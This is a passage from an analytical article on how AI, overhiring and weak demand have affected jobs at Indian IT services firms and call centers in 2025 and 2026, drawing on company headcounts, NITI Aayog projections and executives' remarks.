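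On the other hand, someone who uses these tools every day learns things that a detached observer doesn't. Aeos had no outside investors and, by Mayya's account, almost no margin for error, so he had good reason to notice when a tool failed to save money. He also published facts that weaken the most dramatic version of his story, including the rapid hiring, the failed projects, and his admission that some of the work clients paid for was simple. He disclosed the 300 employees too, which he would have left out if he had only wanted to sell the idea of companies without workers.

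Mayya's experience is direct evidence of what AI can do in video production and of whether companies, including large ones, will pay for results. It is much less informative about a bank's 20-year-old payment system or the thousands of engineers an IT services company assigns to maintain it.

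## What has happened to Indian IT jobs in 2025 and 2026

On July 27, 2025, TCS, India's largest IT services company, announced its largest layoff to date. It would cut 2% of its workforce that fiscal year, about 12,200 people, mainly in middle and senior management. Analysts quoted in Deccan Herald saw the cuts as the start of a broader wave of layoffs caused by AI, but TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, denied that AI was the reason. He blamed mismatched skills and the difficulty of finding projects for some employees. "It is not because that we need less people," he said, according to Reuters' *India's new IT playbook begins with layoffs* (2025).

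It is hard to tell how many people TCS dismissed. In TCS's *Earnings Conference Call* (2025), held that October, the head of human resources said the company had released 1% of its workforce, about 6,000 people, for skill mismatch. It had set aside 11.35 billion rupees for severance. But headcount fell by 19,755, to 593,314, in the quarter covered by the call. In Outlook Business' *TCS Cut Nearly 20,000 Jobs in Q2, Union Alleges Forced Resignations* (2025), the union NITES alleged that managers had forced people out, and argued that a falling attrition rate showed the exits weren't voluntary. TCS acknowledged some involuntary departures under its policies on performance and on employees without a project (the "bench"). The fall in headcount doesn't show how many people TCS dismissed, because a company this size with attrition of about 13% a year loses some 20,000 people every quarter, and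 could shrink that much just by not replacing them.

Gaurav Vasu, the founder of the research firm UnearthInsight, was the source of the estimate that the industry might lose up to half a million jobs. He told Reuters that 400,000 to 500,000 people were at risk of layoffs over the next two to three years because their skills did not match what clients wanted, and that about 70% of them had 4 to 12 years' experience. The total would be 7 to 9% of the technology workforce. His estimate covers possible layoffs rather than net job losses, so it would include someone laid off by TCS who then joined a bank's office in Bengaluru. The period he gave ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so it is too early to judge the estimate.

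### The net gain of 17 jobs

India's five largest IT services firms together added a net 17 people from April to December 2025, compared with 17,764 in the same months of 2024, according to figures reported in January 2026. People Matters' *TCS to Wipro* credits the figure to The Economic Times. Visit in Rajasthan's *Tech wreck*, a repost of a newspaper report, gives a breakdown that adds up to 17: TCS lost 25,816 people, while Infosys gained 13,456, Wipro 9,740, HCLTech 1,885 and Tech Mahindra 752.

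Other published figures differ slightly. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that the five firms gained 3,097 employees in the first six of those months, and the breakdown's source reports that they lost 2,174 in the next three, which leaves a gain of 923. Motilal Oswal's *Indian IT firms face flat hiring in 9MFY26* (2026) reports that hiring fell by 105% from the year before, which implies a net loss of nearly 900. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech alone employ more than 1.1 million people, so all these changes are close to zero relative to the firms' size. Hiring had stalled, but the exact figure of 17 is not reliable.

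The total also combines companies with very different results. TCS's four rivals together added 25,833 people, though some did so partly by buying other firms.

### The recovery in 2026

The same five companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, including 13,537 at TCS. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives TCS's September headcount as 598,056, still about 15,000 below June 2025. The headline misprints the quarterly gain, which was 4,258. HCLTech's headcount reached a record, according to *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (IANS, 2026).

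| Company | Employees, September 2025 | Employees, September 2026 | Headcount growth, July to September 2026 | Revenue growth, same quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,314 | 598,056 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Infosys | 331,991 | 332,542 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| HCLTech | 226,640 | 230,339 | 2.9% | 2.3% |

The Infosys headcounts come from EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026), and the revenue growth comes from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). In the latest quarter, headcount grew slightly faster than revenue at all three companies. This counts against the idea that Indian IT can now grow without hiring, although one quarter is a short time and new graduates usually need training before a client will pay for them.

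The recovery is not secure either. When Infosys reported its results for the last quarter of 2025, its chief executive, Salil Parekh, expected to keep adding staff. Its headcount then fell by almost 9,000 in six months, and by September 2026 it had regained only half of that number. Wipro's headcount dropped sharply in the same quarter that the other four companies added staff. Vasu told Business Standard that the gains were not a sign of revival, and expected the year's total to be the lowest of the decade.

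The companies are hiring more freshers than they are adding to their net headcount. In the six months to September, about 24,000 freshers joined TCS, 8,000 Infosys, 7,200 HCLTech and 1,000 Wipro. These four companies hired roughly 40,000 freshers, while the combined headcount of all five grew by 16,055. Departures across the five must therefore have exceeded experienced hires by at least 24,000.

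Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, sees the worst job losses among people with 5 to 12 years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support. The staffing pyramid would suggest a different pattern, because if AI does the work of freshers, companies should stop recruiting them before cutting other jobs. Sharma says AI is reducing the routine work in these mid-career jobs, and that many who lose them lack the skills for the specialized roles where hiring is growing by around 16% a year. Cost is probably part of the reason, since an experienced tester earns more than a fresher. TCS's finance chief credited "rebalancing of pyramid" with adding 0.4 percentage points to the company's profit margin in the quarter of the big cuts.

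Freshers are not safe either. TCS used to announce a campus hiring figure of 40,000, and made 25,000 offers for the current fiscal year.

### Overhiring, weak demand and AI

Much of the slump has causes that predate coding agents. The five companies hired a record 273,000 people in the fiscal year that ended in March 2022 and 94,400 more in the next six months, according to the credit rating agency ICRA. They expected the pandemic's demand for software to last. Then clients in the United States and Europe cut back, and the firms used existing staff to meet the remaining demand. ICRA found that their combined headcount shrank for seven quarters up to June 2024, so the decline began in the last quarter of 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year, so generative AI cannot have started the decline.

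TCS's choice of whom to dismiss also fits this explanation. In *TCS layoffs and the ghosts of past*, from the same Zerodha newsletter as Kashish's articles, Krishna reports that many of those dismissed were project managers with 10 to 20 years' experience, who coordinate work and handle clients' complaints. The seven largest firms had about 490,000 people with 9 to 17 years' experience and only 460,000 with less than five, so their staffing hardly formed a pyramid. Idle employees made up nearly 10% of TCS's payroll costs. None of TCS's main rivals made cuts on this scale. If AI had been the main cause, those rivals would probably have made similar cuts, since they had the same tools and similar clients.

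Demand stayed weak in 2025 as clients who were worried about inflation and American tariffs put off optional projects. But Akshat Agarwal, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, noted that clients were also asking suppliers to pass on productivity gains, and more often as AI spread. A company may therefore need fewer people because a client has read about AI and demanded a discount, even before any AI system has taken over the work. Whether to attribute that reduction to AI or to weak demand is partly a matter of definition.

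The best direct evidence for displacement comes from HCLTech. *Has AI broken the Indian IT model*, by Kashish, quotes its chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, as saying in 2025 that productivity improvements had led the company to release "a good amount of people". Some were hard to place elsewhere because automation now met the need for entry-level skills. Unlike Krithivasan, he was admitting something inconvenient. Yet HCLTech now employs more people than ever.

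AI is therefore a poor explanation for the decline that began in 2022 and a partial explanation for what happened in 2025, but it has probably affected jobs in testing, maintenance and support a good deal.

### Coding agents in Indian IT

In March 2024, Devin fixed about one in seven of its test problems. Two years later, Tech Mahindra was rebuilding its application development and maintenance business around AI agents. Kashish reports that the company's chief operating officer, Atul Soneja, said this was more than a change of name.

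Nitin Rakesh, the chief executive of the IT company Mphasis, said many clients now want bidders to show a working system in a test environment instead of describing it in a long written proposal. That request is reasonable only if bidders can now build prototypes quickly.

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, said building applications had become so simple that companies might often write their own software instead of buying it. Someone would have to build and maintain that software, and some of the work could go to Indian IT services firms at the expense of product companies. The three executives' remarks include no success rates or costs, and all three had AI services to sell.

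### Why higher productivity need not cut jobs one for one

If an agent lets each engineer do more, the number of jobs depends on how much more work clients order. If output per worker rises by a fraction p and the work clients order rises by a fraction g, the company needs (1+g)/(1+p) times as many workers as before. The figures below, which are not Mayya's model, illustrate this for a company with 100 engineers and a 40% rise in output per worker.

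| Growth in work demanded | Engineers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 71 |
| 20% | 86 |
| 40% | 100 |

If demand doesn't grow, a 40% rise in productivity removes about 29% of the jobs, because 71 engineers can do the work that used to take 100. The company would have to hire if demand grew by more than 40%.

Demand may grow because AI makes software cheaper. Vijayakumar said a deal once worth $100 million might now bring in about $80 million. At that discount, a company needs 25% more work to keep its revenue steady. But if productivity has risen by 40%, even with the extra work it needs only about 89 workers for every 100 it had before. Revenue can therefore hold steady while jobs are lost, which may satisfy investors but not employees.

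The changes in company accounts are much smaller than 40%. TCS reported that its revenue grew by 3.2% at constant exchange rates in the year to June 2026, while its workforce shrank by 3.1%. Revenue per employee therefore rose by about 6.5%, and some of that rise must come from removing idle staff. But if prices are falling, revenue per employee understates the gain in output per employee.

### NITI Aayog's scenarios to 2031

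The most detailed official projections for India depend on the same balance between productivity and demand. In October 2025 NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, published its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, prepared with the consulting firm BCG and Nasscom. It counts 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in 2023, a figure higher than Nasscom's usual total because it includes those employed in other sectors. It projects that the number could fall to 6 million by 2031 if India carries on as before, or rise to 10 million if it adapts.

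The report assumes that IT services revenue will grow by 3 to 9% a year and that the price of each full-time worker will rise by 5 to 8% a year, as AI makes workers more productive and the average employee becomes more skilled. Dividing revenue growth by price growth gives the growth in jobs. From a base of 7.75 million, 3% annual revenue growth would lead to between 5.3 and 6.6 million jobs after eight years, and 9% would lead to between 8.3 and 10.5 million. The published scenarios fall inside those ranges. The number of jobs therefore depends mostly on revenue growth, which has recently been closer to the bottom of the assumed range. Vasu put it at 2 to 4% in October 2026.

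The productivity assumptions may also be too cautious by now. BCG studied more than 35 client accounts and found that productivity in software development improved by 10 to 20% overall, and by 50 or 60% for simple applications. Coding and testing improved most, while working out requirements and deploying software improved by no more than 10%. BCG's observations date from October 2025 at the latest, so they don't include any later improvement in coding agents.

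NITI Aayog used the projections to argue for a national program of AI training. The foreword to its report says India could create up to 4 million new opportunities, but that figure is probably the difference between the two scenarios. The better scenario adds only 2 to 2.5 million technology jobs to the 2023 total. Training may help India win a larger share of the work, but training alone cannot make American clients order more.

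### Call centers

BPO should be more exposed than software, since chatbots can already answer many routine questions about orders and refunds. NITI Aayog nevertheless gives examples of companies that still need people. The payments company Klarna began rehiring human agents after admitting that relying only on chatbots had lowered the quality of its work. Researchers at Stanford found that AI assistance made customer support agents more productive and less likely to leave, and that no jobs were cut. Neither example comes from an Indian call center, and a company may later hire fewer agents if each one can handle more calls.

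AI may also bring call-centre work to India. NITI Aayog describes software that softens accents and translates speech as people talk, which makes it easier for companies to move calls from rich countries to cheaper ones. It says leading customer service firms are reporting more jobs in India for this reason, though the Indian head of one such firm, Teleperformance, sat on the council that advised on the report. If this is right, India could gain call-centre jobs even if the number worldwide falls.

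NITI Aayog projects that India will have between 1.8 and 3.1 million customer service jobs in 2031, compared with 2 to 2.5 million in 2023. That range is too wide to tell whether the jobs moving to India will outnumber those lost to automation. Relocation looks more temporary than automation, because a chatbot good enough to replace an agent in Ohio can eventually replace one in Pune.

### Vembu, Joshi and the jobs boom

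In February 2026, Sridhar Vembu of Zoho advised programmers to consider other livelihoods. That summer he said that Indian IT no longer creates jobs as it once did, partly because AI and data centers have become so expensive, according to Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns* (2026). By this argument, spending on AI can reduce hiring even if AI does none of the work, because it uses money that would have gone to salaries. TCS, for example, plans to build a gigawatt of data center capacity, compared with 1.4 gigawatts in all of India in early 2026. However, a company can raise new money for a data center, so this spending doesn't have to come out of salaries.

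Mohit Joshi, the chief executive of Tech Mahindra, expects demand to continue in another form. He proposes selling "service tokens", each representing a defined piece of a client's work, such as one step in paying its suppliers. The client would buy the same token whether a person or software did the work, and the mix could change over time. This is close to the outcome-based work that Mayya recommends. It is a reasonable argument that companies like Joshi's will still have something to sell, but a weaker argument that their employees will keep their jobs, because clients would buy the tokens even if few people were needed to deliver them.

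Hindustan Times' *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (2026) took the most optimistic view that September, arguing that AI's first effects on employment looked positive. It allowed that AI might eventually make many people unemployable but saw "no sign of it yet". The article was about the whole world, and India's position is unusual because so much of its IT industry works for companies abroad. If AI helps those companies grow, they may send more work to Indian IT firms. But a few of their own engineers, using AI agents, may also be able to do the work they used to send to India.
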